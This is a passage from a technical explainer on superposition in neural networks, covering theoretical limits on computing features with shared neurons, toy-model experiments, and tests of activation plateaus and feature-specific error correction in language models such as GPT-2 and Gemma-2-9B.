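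The two kinds of model do have similarities. In GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, the most frequently active neurons write against what they read, and the correlation that Gerstner and Schütze report for OLMo-7B suggests the same pattern. Alignment is also limited in both kinds of model. Gurnee and colleagues found that the cosine stays between roughly −0.8 and 0.8, and the main cluster of gated neurons stays clearly below 1.

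## Why superposition calls for noise suppression

Superposition is one reason a network might need neurons that strengthen some feature readings and weaken others. A layer that acts on a reading also acts on the interference in it from other features. A nonlinear layer can remove most of this interference as long as few features are active at once, while a linear layer can remove almost none of it.

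### Separating signal from interference

Suppose a stream with $d = 4096$ dimensions carries 100,000 features in random directions, and 50 of them are active with strength 1. The interference on an inactive feature then behaves like Gaussian noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{50/4096}$, or about 0.11. The reading along an active feature has almost the same noise, but its mean is 1.

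A detector with a threshold of 0.5 can separate active features from inactive ones. An inactive feature passes only if its noise exceeds 4.5 standard deviations, which happens about 3 times in a million. Across 100,000 features, that gives an average of about 0.3 false activations per input. With 400 active features, the standard deviation rises to 0.31, so the threshold is only 1.6 standard deviations above zero. About 5,500 inactive features then pass it, far more than the 400 active ones.

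| Active features | Threshold | False activations per input | Active features missed per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0001 |
| 50 | 0.62 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 400 | 0.5 | 5,500 | 22 |
| 400 | 0.8 | 520 | 100 |

Inactive features far outnumber active ones, so a threshold above the midpoint works better. The value of 0.62 comes from a formula in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical study of detectors like these. With 400 active features, no threshold works well, because one high enough to remove the false activations also discards many of the real features.

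Arranging the directions more carefully would hardly reduce the noise. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, give a lower bound for linear readouts of $m$ features. If each readout returns 1 for its own feature, its squared response to the other features averages at least

$$\frac{m - d}{d\,(m - 1)}.$$

For $m = 100{,}000$ and $d = 4096$, the square root of this is 0.0153, while random directions give 0.0156. The best possible arrangement is therefore only about 2% better than a random one. (The bound weights all pairs of features equally, so a network could still gain by giving the larger overlaps to features that never occur together.)

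This bound limits how accurately a linear readout can recover a feature's strength. Detecting whether the feature is present is easier, and a threshold can do it without error. In an extreme example from Shi and colleagues, two sparse features share a single dimension, with one pointing in the positive direction and the other in the negative direction. A ReLU applied to the stream recovers the first, a ReLU applied to its negative recovers the second, and both are correct unless the two features are active together. As the features become rarer, the share of their variance that the ReLUs leave unexplained shrinks towards zero, whereas the best linear decoder always leaves half of it unexplained. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, use the same device in a toy model, with a learned bias and a ReLU at the output to suppress interference.

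The calculation with 100,000 features assumes that the directions are random, that every active feature has the same strength, and that each detector reads exactly the right direction. A real feature with a strength of 0.3 would count as noise. The noise also depends on everything in the stream, including features the layer does not read. Li and colleagues show that if the features a layer reads make up a quarter of the active directions, the layer needs four times as many dimensions.

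The least realistic assumption is that every feature has its own detector. That would take 100,000 neurons, but an MLP layer of OLMo-7B has 11,008. A network with more features than neurons has to suppress noise with neurons that many features share.

### Computing with shared neurons

An MLP also has to compute new features, such as "French and past tense", from the ones it reads. It may have to compute more of these new features than it has neurons, which researchers call computation in superposition. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how this could work for features that are either present (1) or absent (0).

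Hänni and colleagues count a feature as computed only if some fixed readout vector gives its value to within a small error $\varepsilon$ on every permitted input. A weaker condition would require only that some boundary separate the inputs with the feature from those without it. They prove that the AND of two features that meet only this weaker condition can be impossible for any MLP layer to compute. If inputs can lie arbitrarily close to the boundary on either side, an MLP layer can't turn them into clearly different outputs, because its slope is limited.

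A single neuron can compute the AND of two features $a$ and $b$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$, which is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. Giving every pair of $m$ features its own neuron would take $m(m-1)/2$ neurons, or 499,500 for 1,000 features.

Hänni and colleagues use far fewer neurons by assigning each one a random subset of the features. Each neuron has a weight of 1 on every feature in its subset and a bias of −1, so it fires when at least two of those features are present. Each pair of features appears together in several neurons' subsets, and the average activation of those neurons is the readout for that pair.

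Suppose "French" and "past tense" share 20 neurons. If both features are present, all 20 fire and the readout, which is their average, is at least 1. If "French" is present with "sport" instead, only those of the 20 that also read "sport" fire. If there is one such neuron, the readout is 0.05 instead of 0. Each additional active feature creates more of these coincidences, so the scheme works only when few features are active.

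The number of neurons this takes depends on how the input represents its features. If each input feature has its own coordinate, the number grows only as a power of $\log m$. If the input features are themselves in superposition, each neuron also picks up interference from features outside its subset, and one layer needs about $\sqrt{m}$ neurons. The paper's abstract gives a larger figure, about $m^{2/3}$, which matches its theorem for deep networks.

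All these figures leave out logarithmic factors, which can be enormous. Shi and colleagues calculate that the factor in the version with separate coordinates, $\log_2^8 m$, is about $2.5 \times 10^{10}$ for a million features. The results therefore describe how the width grows with the number of features but don't give a usable estimate for a layer of realistic size.

Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights already makes the AND of every pair of features readable, so training would not need to find a precise arrangement of weights. As with single features, a probe's success in reading a combination of features doesn't show that the model uses that combination.

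### Why errors grow with depth, and how a layer can remove them

Each of these layers leaves a small error in every readout. The next layer computes with these inexact values, and each of its neurons adds up the errors of the many features it reads. If every layer tripled the error, an error of 0.01 would grow to 0.81 after four layers, making present features hard to distinguish from absent ones. Hänni and colleagues warn that the error can grow exponentially. To prevent this, they insert an error-correction layer after each computing layer.

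The correction layer gives each feature a new code, which consists of a random set of about $\sqrt{d/k}$ neurons, where $k$ is the number of active features, and a random sign for each neuron. The layer then does the following:

1. It reads every feature along its old direction.
2. It adds each reading to the neurons in that feature's new code, with the appropriate signs.
3. It rounds the total at each neuron to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2.

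Reading and writing are both linear, so they combine into a single $d \times d$ matrix. The layer therefore needs no separate detector for each feature. The rounding function is a staircase made of ReLUs. One of its steps is

$$3\,\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac13) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac23)\big],$$

which is 0 below 1/3, 1 above 2/3, and rises with a slope of 3 in between. A total of 0.2 becomes 0, and a total of 0.9 becomes 1. Near whole numbers the slope is zero, so small errors disappear completely. A network with such layers should ignore small perturbations of its activations, a prediction that researchers have since tested on language models.

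Rounding fails when the error at a neuron exceeds 1/3, and this limits how many features the layer can handle. The limit follows from a short calculation, if we ignore the dependence on $k$. Each feature uses about $\sqrt{d}$ of the $d$ neurons, so each neuron serves about $m/\sqrt{d}$ features. Each of these features contributes a reading error of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ with a random sign, so the total error is about

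$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \cdot \sqrt{\frac{m}{\sqrt{d}}} = \frac{\sqrt{m}}{d^{3/4}}.$$

This stays below a fixed constant only if $m$ is at most about $d^{1.5}$. (Rounding can also fail where three or more active features use the same neuron, but sparsity makes this rare.)

A network of width $d$ can emulate a circuit of logic gates whose width is about $d^{1.5}$ by alternating computing layers with correction layers. It needs twice as many layers as the circuit, and the circuit's depth can be any polynomial in its width. The guarantee covers all but a negligible fraction of sparse inputs. Shi and colleagues caution that the argument is a proof sketch with draft supporting material.

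For $d = 4096$, $d^{1.5}$ is about 262,000 features. But with that many features, the formula above gives a typical error of 1, three times what the rounding can tolerate. The number of features a layer of this size could actually handle depends on constants and logarithmic factors that the theorem leaves out.

Cleaning up the features before computing with them can also save dimensions. Li and colleagues compare two tasks for a layer of threshold detectors when there are $k^4$ features, of which $k$ are active. Recovering every feature takes about $18\,k \log k$ dimensions, while computing every pairwise AND directly from the noisy vector takes about $50\,k \log k$. The AND task needs more because each detector adds two readings, and so picks up the noise of both, but still has to distinguish a total of 1 from a total of 2.

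Each layer in the design by Hänni and colleagues replaces the previous vector, whereas an MLP in a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, leaving the old noise in place. An error-correcting MLP would therefore also have to subtract that noise, or write the clean features strongly enough to outweigh it. Subtraction would require neurons that dampen what they read. Gerstner and Schütze tentatively suggested that the "again" neuron does this when it responds to unrelated text.

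### A limit on what a layer can compute

The construction by Hänni and colleagues shows what is possible but leaves open whether a better design could compute far more. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) prove a limit for a broad class of tasks.

Their argument relies on counting functions. In a fixed architecture, the weights determine which ANDs the network computes and in what order the results appear. The $q$ results can appear in $q!$ different orders, and each order needs different weights. The weights must therefore contain at least $\log_2 q!$ bits, which grows in proportion to $q \log q$.

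A layer that connects $n$ neurons to $n$ others has $n^2$ weights. If the number of layers and the number of bits per weight are fixed, $n^2$ must grow at least as fast as $q \log q$, where $q$ is the number of features the network computes. So $n$ neurons can compute at most on the order of $n^2/\log n$ features. Allowing the network to make mistakes on some inputs does not remove the limit.

Storing features takes far less space than computing them. When few features are active at a time, $q$ of them fit into a space with only about $\log q$ dimensions. The number of almost perpendicular directions in a stream is therefore a poor guide to how many features an MLP can compute. With the unknown constant set to 1, an MLP with 4096 neurons can compute at most about 1.4 million features.

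Adler and Shavit also describe a network that comes close to their limit, needing only slightly more than $\sqrt{q}$ neurons, compared with about $q^{2/3}$ for the deep construction by Hänni and colleagues. Its outputs are exact, so errors don't accumulate across layers. Where each input affects only a few outputs, the network sends it through a separate channel for each of those outputs, and the channels share neurons. According to Shi and colleagues, later work by Adler and others found signs of such channels in the weights of small trained networks.

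The lower bound applies to architectures that must be able to compute any function in a large family. A single function may need far fewer neurons. For example, the one-layer network by Hänni and colleagues computes all $m(m-1)/2$ ANDs with about $\sqrt{m}$ neurons. This is fewer than the bound would allow, but the bound doesn't apply because "all pairs" is one fixed task, so the weights don't have to specify which pairs to compute. A language model probably has to learn many arbitrary associations, which makes the bound relevant, but nobody knows what share of an MLP's computation is devoted to them.

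### Do trained networks compute in superposition?

Researchers chose the weights in these designs by hand. Gradient training might not find anything similar. An early example seemed to show that it does, but turned out to be misleading.

As Shi and colleagues recount, Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to output the ReLU of each of 100 sparse features, whose values could be positive or negative. The network had a residual connection and received the features as random directions in a larger space. It achieved a lower loss than it would have by computing 50 features perfectly and ignoring the other 50, and Braun and colleagues concluded that it computed more functions than it had neurons.

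Bhagat and colleagues found a different explanation. The random directions overlap slightly, and combined with the residual connection, this makes the task equivalent to producing

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx,$$

where $M$ is a matrix of small mixing weights that come from the overlaps. Part of the target is thus a linear mixture of the inputs, and the network can reduce its loss by fitting some of this mixture. When Bhagat and colleagues set $M$ to zero, the advantage over the simple strategy disappeared, even in a network that they had first trained with the mixing.

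Two other observations fit this account. As Bhagat and colleagues increased the strength of the mixing, the advantage rose to a peak and then fell, and the neurons' reading and output weights lined up with the 50 leading directions of $M$. Shi and colleagues note that these curves come from single runs, and that a hand-built solution based on the mixing term reproduces the pattern but not the full reduction in loss. The details are unsettled, but the result with $M$ set to zero still undermines the original claim.

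In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection and changed the loss function. With the usual squared error, or $L^2$ loss, the network still learned half the features and ignored the rest. With $L^4$ loss, which averages the fourth power of the errors, it learned all 100 features about equally well. The simple strategy of learning only half the features had about 28 times as high a loss. The network spread its error evenly with every exponent above 2 that they tried, from 2.5 to 8.

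A short calculation suggests why the exponent matters. When each input has one active feature of strength 1, the network's responses to the 100 possible inputs form a 100 × 100 matrix. Its rank is at most 50 because the responses all pass through 50 neurons. The ideal response is the identity matrix, and a matrix of rank 50 can't approximate it with a total squared error below 50. The simple strategy already reaches 50, with an error of 0 on half the features and 1 on the other half, so sharing neurons can't lower the squared error on these inputs. Fourth powers favour many small errors over a few large ones. A hundred errors of 0.1 add up to 1 when squared, the same as a single error of 1, but their fourth powers add up to only 0.01.

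Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also worked out how the network does it. The input weights fall into two groups, one near 0.34 and the other near −0.02. The large weights connect each feature to 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron to 10 to 12 features. The output weights are close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, so they roughly undo the encoding.

To test whether these sets of neurons identify the features, they moved the activation values produced by one feature onto the neurons of another. The strongest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tried. They then rebuilt the network from the list of sets and three numbers: the large input weight, the small input weight and the scale of the output weights. The rebuilt network's loss was only 1.13 times the original's.

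The small negative weights seem to work as a threshold. At the average values, an active feature of strength 1 pushes the neurons outside its set down to −0.02. A second feature that uses one of those neurons must then exceed a strength of about 0.06 to activate it.

This is good evidence that a trained network can compute in superposition, and its sparse code resembles the one that Hänni and colleagues proposed. But the network has only one layer and lacks the error correction that deep circuits need. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether correction layers would appear in deeper networks. Language models are also trained on the log-probability of the next token rather than on either of these losses, and we can't tell from the toy results which kind of solution that training tends to produce.

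Borobia and colleagues found a similar contrast between the losses in 400 small networks. The cross-talk remaining under the best linear readout was 19 to 32 times the theoretical minimum in networks trained with $L^2$ loss, and within 0.02% of the minimum in those trained with $L^4$ loss. But random codes are just as close to the minimum, so the $L^4$ result shows that these networks treat features evenly, not that training found an especially efficient arrangement.

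### Why the trained network shrinks its outputs

The $L^4$ network undershoots its targets. When a single feature is active with a positive value $v$, its output is about $0.81\,v$, and the factor is nearly the same for all 100 features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim attribute this to interference. An active feature leaks through shared neurons into the outputs of inactive features, which should be zero. On average, only two of the 100 features are active, so shrinking all the outputs is worthwhile because it reduces the many leaks, even though it makes the active features' outputs too small.

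We can use the bound from Borobia and colleagues to estimate how much shrinking is best. With 100 features and 50 neurons, the squared leak into the other outputs averages at least 1/99 of the squared correct output. Assume that one feature is active with strength 1, that its output is $c$, and that it leaks equally into the other 99 outputs. The sum of the fourth powers of the errors is then

$$(1 - c)^4 + 99 \left(\frac{c}{\sqrt{99}}\right)^4 = (1 - c)^4 + \frac{c^4}{99}.$$

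This is smallest at $c \approx 0.82$, where it is 44% lower than at $c = 1$. The estimate is close to the measured 0.81, but some of the agreement may be luck because the estimate leaves out inputs with several active features.

The network therefore dampens every active feature by the same factor. The threshold still makes it respond differently to present and absent features. If a feature is present on its own, a small change in its strength reaches the output at 81% of its size. If the feature is absent while another is strongly active, most of its neurons are off, and a change of less than about 0.06 has little effect.

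A network can suppress interference without amplifying anything, so a test for noise suppression in language models that checks only for gains above 1 could miss it. A better test compares the gains for present and absent features.

### Average accuracy, reliability and robustness

How well a layer computes in superposition depends on the standard for errors, and Li and colleagues distinguish two. One requires the average number of wrong outputs per input to be close to zero. The other, which they call reliability, requires all outputs to be correct on almost every input.

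When $m$ is vastly larger than $k$, a detector for pairwise ANDs of features in random directions, with its threshold at the midpoint, needs about $16\,k \log m$ dimensions to meet the standard for average errors, but only $8\,k \log m$ to meet the standard for reliability. With the best threshold, it needs about $4\,k \log m$ and $2\,k \log m$, respectively.

The gap arises because many ANDs depend on the same reading. If interference makes one inactive feature read unusually high, its ANDs with many active features can all fail together. Such inputs are rare, but each produces so many errors that they dominate the average. In one simulation by Li and colleagues, all 4,096 sampled inputs gave correct outputs, although the expected number of errors per input was about $2.8 \times 10^{19}$. The simulation assumed $1024^{64}$ features, far more than any real network has, but a milder version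 of the effect appears at smaller sizes.

Even when each output is rarely wrong, a layer can make at least one error on many inputs. In the example with 50 active features and a threshold of 0.5, each inactive feature had only a 3-in-a-million chance of a false activation, yet about a quarter of inputs would have at least one. Li and colleagues mention a more extreme case, where fewer than one output in $10^{21}$ is wrong on average but the layer still fails on most inputs. They argue that anyone claiming a trained layer computes in superposition should state which standard of accuracy it meets. The evidence for the 50-neuron network is mostly about average error, so it doesn't show how often all 100 outputs are accurate at once.

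A large number of features per neuron doesn't identify the mechanism either. Li and colleagues show that if the features don't have to be stored as directions, $2k$ numbers are enough to make every pairwise AND readable with a threshold. Such a code would be fragile because it relies on very large coefficients and tiny margins, but it shows that counting dimensions can't replace examining the weights.

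The guarantees also assume that the active features are a random set, chosen without regard to their directions. An adversary could pick features that all overlap with the same reading direction, so their contributions would add up instead of partly cancelling, and the interference would grow in proportion to $k$ rather than $\sqrt{k}$. Protecting against every possible set of active features takes on the order of $k^2 \log m$ dimensions, compared with $k \log m$ for random sets.

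An adversary who can change the stored vector directly has an even easier task. With 50 active features, the vector has a length of about 7, but a change of length about 1 in the right direction is enough to flip the most vulnerable output.

The features active in ordinary text fall somewhere between a random set and one an adversary would choose. Features such as "French" and "Paris" often occur together, and their directions may well be related. Interference in a language model could therefore be greater than the amount calculated for a random set, or smaller if training has moved the directions of such features apart.

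## Tests of whether language models privilege feature directions

If language models correct errors as the theory suggests, they should hardly respond to a small random change in an activation but should respond to a change of the same size along a single feature. In a stream with 4096 dimensions, a random change of length 10 typically shifts the reading along any given feature by about 0.16, which a threshold can remove. A change of the same length along one feature direction shifts that feature's reading by 10.

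Researchers test whether a language model privileges feature directions by altering an activation in an early layer, running the rest of the model, and measuring how much a late layer or the output changes.

### Activation plateaus

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, ran GPT-2 Small on short pieces of web text. Near the start of the model, they rotated the last token's residual stream activation towards a random direction, keeping its length fixed, and measured the change in the next-token probabilities. The probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. This flat region around a real activation is called an activation plateau. When they started instead from an artificial activation, drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations, the probabilities began to change immediately.

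Heimersheim and Mendel also reported that the plateau ended sooner when they moved the activation towards another real activation than towards an artificial one. This seemed to support the theory, because two real activations should differ in a limited number of features. But Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found that the comparison was flawed, because moving towards another activation also subtracts the current one, and directions that include this subtraction have larger effects. When they used the difference between two unrelated activations instead, real and artificial activations gave almost the same result. Heimersheim has since written in a note on the original post that he is less confident in the earlier finding.

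The evidence for the plateaus themselves is stronger. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved the last-token activation in a straight line from its value for one prompt to its value for another. They did this after the first layer of OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts. The final activation typically stayed almost constant, jumped somewhere in the middle, and then stayed almost constant again. The jump was sharper in larger models and sharpened during training. In models with random weights, the final activation changed at a nearly steady rate, so the plateaus are learned.

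In a few hand-picked examples, the jump also depended on the prompts' meaning. The smallest Qwen2 model showed a clear jump between "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "very" replaced by "in", but its output changed at a nearly steady rate between prompts ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust". Janiak and colleagues take this to mean that similar prompts share a stable region.

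Plateaus alone are weak evidence for error correction in superposition. In a comment on the post by Heimersheim and Mendel, Lawrence argued that any accurate model should have plateaus, because many slightly different inputs call for the same prediction and a model that predicts well can't be very sensitive to the differences. Heimersheim agreed that the results don't show whether the model uses superposition. He replied that good predictions explain why a model should be insensitive, but not how its layers achieve this, which still requires some form of error correction.

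### Where plateaus come from

In *Activation Plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) looked for the components responsible for the plateaus. They moved activations between pairs of prompts such as "The house was big" and "The house was in" in GPT-2 Large and recorded every later layer. With each layer, the plateaus grew flatter and the boundary between them grew sharper.

They then repeated the experiment with the MLP output at every layer frozen at its average over all the steps between the two prompts. The plateaus disappeared. When they froze the attention outputs in the same way instead, the curves changed only a little. The plateaus also remained in a version of GPT-2 Large without LayerNorm.

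This is the most direct evidence that MLPs cause plateaus, but it comes from example pairs in one older model. The result could have been different because, as Shinkle pointed out in the comments, attention could also produce plateaus. The softmax in an attention head pushes weights towards 0 or 1 when one score is much lower or higher than the others.

Shinkle and Heimersheim also measured the overall size of each MLP's derivative matrix along the path. It peaked at the boundary, so the MLPs respond less to changes near a real activation than to changes at the boundary. But the overall size doesn't distinguish between directions, so an MLP with this pattern could still be insensitive to every direction near a real activation, including the ones that carry meaning.

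### Comparing a feature with a mixture

Error correction of the kind Hänni and colleagues described has to treat feature directions differently from other directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) call this feature-specific error correction and propose a test for it in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They compare the model's response to perturbations along each of two candidate feature directions with its response to perturbations along a mixture of the two. If the model privileges the features, the mixture should need a larger perturbation to produce the same response.

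The default set-up uses Gemma-2-9B. Let $a$ be the activation after layer 2 at the last token of a five-word-piece prompt, and let $\hat d$ be a direction of length 1 at right angles to $a$. A rotation by the angle $\alpha$ gives

$$a(\alpha) = \cos(\alpha)\, a + \sin(\alpha)\, \lVert a \rVert\, \hat d.$$

The rotation keeps the activation's length constant, so a change in length can't explain the response. It also removes the same share of the original activation for every $\hat d$, which avoids the flaw in the 2024 comparison.

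The measurement for a pair of directions, such as "French" and "past tense", then has four steps:

1. Rotate the activation towards "French" and record how far the second-to-last layer moves from its original value. Take the median over 30 prompts. Do the same for "past tense".
2. Set a threshold at half the largest response that the less responsive of the two directions ever reaches.
3. Find the smallest angle at which each direction crosses the threshold. Call these angles $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$.
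4. Rotate towards mixtures $\cos\varphi\, \hat d_1 + \sin\varphi\, \hat d_2$, with $\varphi$ between 0° and 90°, and find the angle $\alpha$ at which each mixture crosses the threshold.

(If the two directions overlap slightly, the overlap is first removed to make them perpendicular.) Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then fit the exponent $p$ in

$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha \cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{\sin\alpha \sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p = 1.$$

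This is the equation of a superellipse. In these coordinates, $p = 2$ gives a circle, larger values make the curve bulge at the corners, and it approaches a square as $p$ goes to infinity.

Suppose "French" and "past tense" each cross the threshold at 30° on their own. For an equal mixture, the equation gives $\sin\alpha = 0.5 \times 2^{1/2 - 1/p}$. With $p = 2$, the mixture also crosses at 30°. With $p = 3$, it crosses at about 34°. In the limit of infinite $p$, it crosses at 45°, where either part is large enough to cross on its own.

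### Why an exponent of 2 privileges nothing

Behind the superellipse is a simple model of the response. The late layer's movement depends on the sum

$$\sum_i w_i\, \lvert f_i \cdot v \rvert^p,$$

where $v$ is the change to the activation, $f_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $w_i$ is the model's sensitivity to it. A change of length 1 along "French" contributes 1 if the weights are 1. An equal mixture of length 1 has components of about 0.71 along each of the two directions. Their squares add up to 1, so with $p = 2$ the mixture has the same effect as the pure feature. Their fourth powers add up to only 0.5, so with $p = 4$ the mixture has to be larger to have the same effect.

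If the two sensitivities differ, an exponent of 2 puts the sensitivity to every mixture between them, so no mixture is harder to detect than both features.

With thousands of features, $p = 2$ fails for a more general reason. The sum becomes $v^\top A v$ for some matrix $A$, which can have no more independent sensitive directions than the stream has dimensions. In a 4096-dimensional stream, no such matrix can be more sensitive to each of 100,000 features than to every direction that isn't a feature. If it is equally sensitive to all directions, features don't stand out. If it is more sensitive to some features than to others, mixtures of the sensitive ones will have larger effects than the least sensitive feature. Exponents above 2 don't have this restriction.

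A linear network also responds quadratically. If the layers in between multiplied $v$ by a matrix $M$, the squared movement of the late layer would be $v^\top M^\top M v$. An exponent above 2 is therefore meant to indicate a nonlinear process that favours particular directions.

### The directions and the results

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested three kinds of candidate feature and three controls.

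- **Contrastive directions** are differences between average activations on matched prompts. For gender, one set has prompts like "He ran home" and the other has prompts like "She ran home". There are 33 of these directions, covering 14 concepts such as tense, wealth and sentiment, 10 natural languages, and 9 programming languages. Most use 30 prompt pairs.
- **SAE latents** are the directions learned by a sparse autoencoder from the Gemma Scope collection. The test uses the 33 that were most active on a sample of web text.
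- **MELBO directions** come from a method by Mack and Turner, which searches for a direction that changes a later layer as much as possible. It needs no labels, and the directions it finds often change a model's behaviour in ways that people can interpret.
- **PCA directions** are those along which activations vary most across 10,000 short pieces of web text.
- **Random-difference directions** follow the contrastive recipe with randomly paired texts. Each is the average of 30 differences between unrelated activations.
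- **Random directions** are drawn evenly from all possible directions.

The random-difference directions are the most demanding control because they have the statistics of real activations and lack only a shared concept. For contrastive and random-difference directions, the analysis keeps only pairs with a cosine below 0.1 in absolute value, because making strongly overlapping directions perpendicular would distort them. This leaves 318 of the 528 contrastive pairs.

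The last column of this table converts the mean exponent into the extra push, measured by $\sin\alpha$, that an equal mixture needs when both directions are equally sensitive.

| Direction type | Mean $p$ | 95% interval | Median $p$ | Extra push for a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 2.30 | 6.2% |
| SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 2.19 | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 2.16 | 3.3% |
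| Random-difference | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 2.02 | 0.8% |
| PCA | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 1.97 | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 2.02 | 0.5% |

The contrastive directions differ clearly from the controls. The evidence for MELBO directions is much weaker, because their interval almost reaches 2 and overlaps the intervals of all three controls. The effect is also small. If "French" and "past tense" each crossed the threshold at 30°, an exponent of 2.42 would put their equal mixture at about 32°. This is far from what would happen if each feature had its own independent threshold.

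The exponent measures something different from sensitivity. An earlier post, *Finding features in Transformers* (2026), compared the angles at which different directions end the plateau in three models. Contrastive directions ended it at much smaller angles than random ones, but SAE directions mostly behaved like random ones, which the post treated as evidence against SAEs finding the features that models compute with. The later test removes each direction's sensitivity by scaling each axis by that direction's own threshold angle. A model can therefore be fairly insensitive to two SAE latents and still respond more to either one than to their mixture. The choice of latents also differed, since the earlier post mainly used those most active on the particular prompt and the later test used those most active across a large sample.

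### Replication, rotation and a network with known features

The contrastive result also holds in five models from other families, with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Yi-1.5-9B, Mistral-7B-v0.3, Qwen3-1.7B and Aya-Expanse-8B. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim varied the layer they perturbed, the layer they measured, the threshold, the source of the prompts and how they measured the response. The mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 throughout. They tested SAE latents only in Gemma.

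Gemma is a surprising choice of main model because Janiak and colleagues had called it a notable exception to the plateaus they saw in other model families. They gave no details, so it's hard to tell whether the two results conflict.

If the exponent tracks features, it should fall as directions move away from those features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this by gradually turning the directions from 40 contrastive pairs towards random ones. The median exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to about 2.0. This shows that the effect is specific to the contrastive directions and those close to them, but it does not show that the contrastive directions are the model's true features.

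They used a small denoising network designed by Vaintrob as a case with known features. It has 1,024 neurons and between 4,096 and 16,384 features, two of which are active at a time. Its task is to remove random noise from its input and return the two active features. The exponent for pairs of true features was between 3 and 3.4. In one example, each of two features crossed the threshold at a perturbation size of 4.1 to 4.3, their equal mixture at 4.70, and a typical random direction at 5.93.

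When the tested directions had a cosine of only about 0.8 with the true features, the exponent dropped to between 2.3 and 2.6, similar to the values in language models. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim conclude that the figures for language models are probably lower bounds, because contrastive directions are imperfect estimates of the true features. That is plausible, but an exponent of 2.4 could equally come from well-estimated features and weak error correction.

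The small network shows that the method can detect error correction where it exists. It isn't evidence that training produces error correction, because the network's weights weren't learned by gradient descent. They are random, apart from a few settings chosen by search, and the activation function, $\tanh^3$, suppresses small inputs by design. Near zero it behaves like $x^3$, so an input of 0.1 becomes about 0.001.

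### Other explanations for the exponent

Even in a linear network, two directions can also produce a fitted exponent above 2 if their effects on the late layer partly cancel. Suppose the two effects are equally large and have a cosine of −0.11 between them. An equal mixture of the directions then needs a push about 6% larger than either direction alone, as it would with an exponent of 2.42. The resulting boundary is a tilted ellipse, but it differs from the superellipse by only about 1% over the range of the measurements. The median fitting errors in the study are below 2%, so a good fit doesn't rule out partial cancellation.

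Cancellation could explain the results only if it were common among contrastive pairs and absent on average among the controls, and there is no obvious reason to expect that. An easy test would be to reverse one of the directions, since the published mixtures contain only positive amounts of both. Cancellation would then become reinforcement and the fitted exponent would fall below 2, whereas selectivity for both directions should keep it above 2.

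Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim themselves raise two other alternatives. Plateaus might come from a general robustness that models learn, with broad basins around typical activations, rather than from the removal of interference. Alternatively, real activations might lie on a manifold, a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the residual stream, and later layers might return any activation that moves off it. The correction would then depend on where the activation is rather than on a fixed list of feature directions.

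Newer evidence makes the idea of basins more credible. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, studied Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They moved activations around circles that passed through pairs of real activations and measured how much a block of layers stretched or compressed each part of the circle. The layers compressed the regions around the two real activations and stretched the region between them, which pushes the two activations apart. Artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones had no such stretched region between them.

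Many layers also shortened the artificial activations while lengthening the real ones. To shorten a vector, a layer's update has to point partly against it, which is very unlikely to happen by chance in thousands of dimensions. As the artificial activations passed through more layers, their growth came to resemble that of real activations. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as gradual error correction, in which the layers move unnatural activations into more natural regions.

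A list of active features may also not fully describe a natural activation. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built artificial activations from SAE latents. Even when these latents matched the statistics and geometry of those in real activations, the artificial activations lacked the plateaus characteristic of real ones. Either the SAE misses some of the features, or the model's robustness depends on more than which features are present.

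However, basins and feature-specific correction are compatible. Finlayson and colleagues found separate basins along directions for refusal and for different languages, so some basins may correspond to features. General robustness alone also doesn't explain why a mixture of feature directions should need a larger push than the individual directions. French text in the past tense is ordinary, so a step towards both features isn't obviously less natural than a step towards one.

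Even if the exponent does reflect error correction, it can't identify features on its own. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with the highest exponent and found some that didn't otherwise behave like features. They describe these experiments as preliminary and tentatively conclude that an exponent above 2 is necessary but not sufficient for a direction to be a feature. The contrastive directions are convincing candidates partly because people chose their meanings in advance.

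### What would separate MLPs from attention

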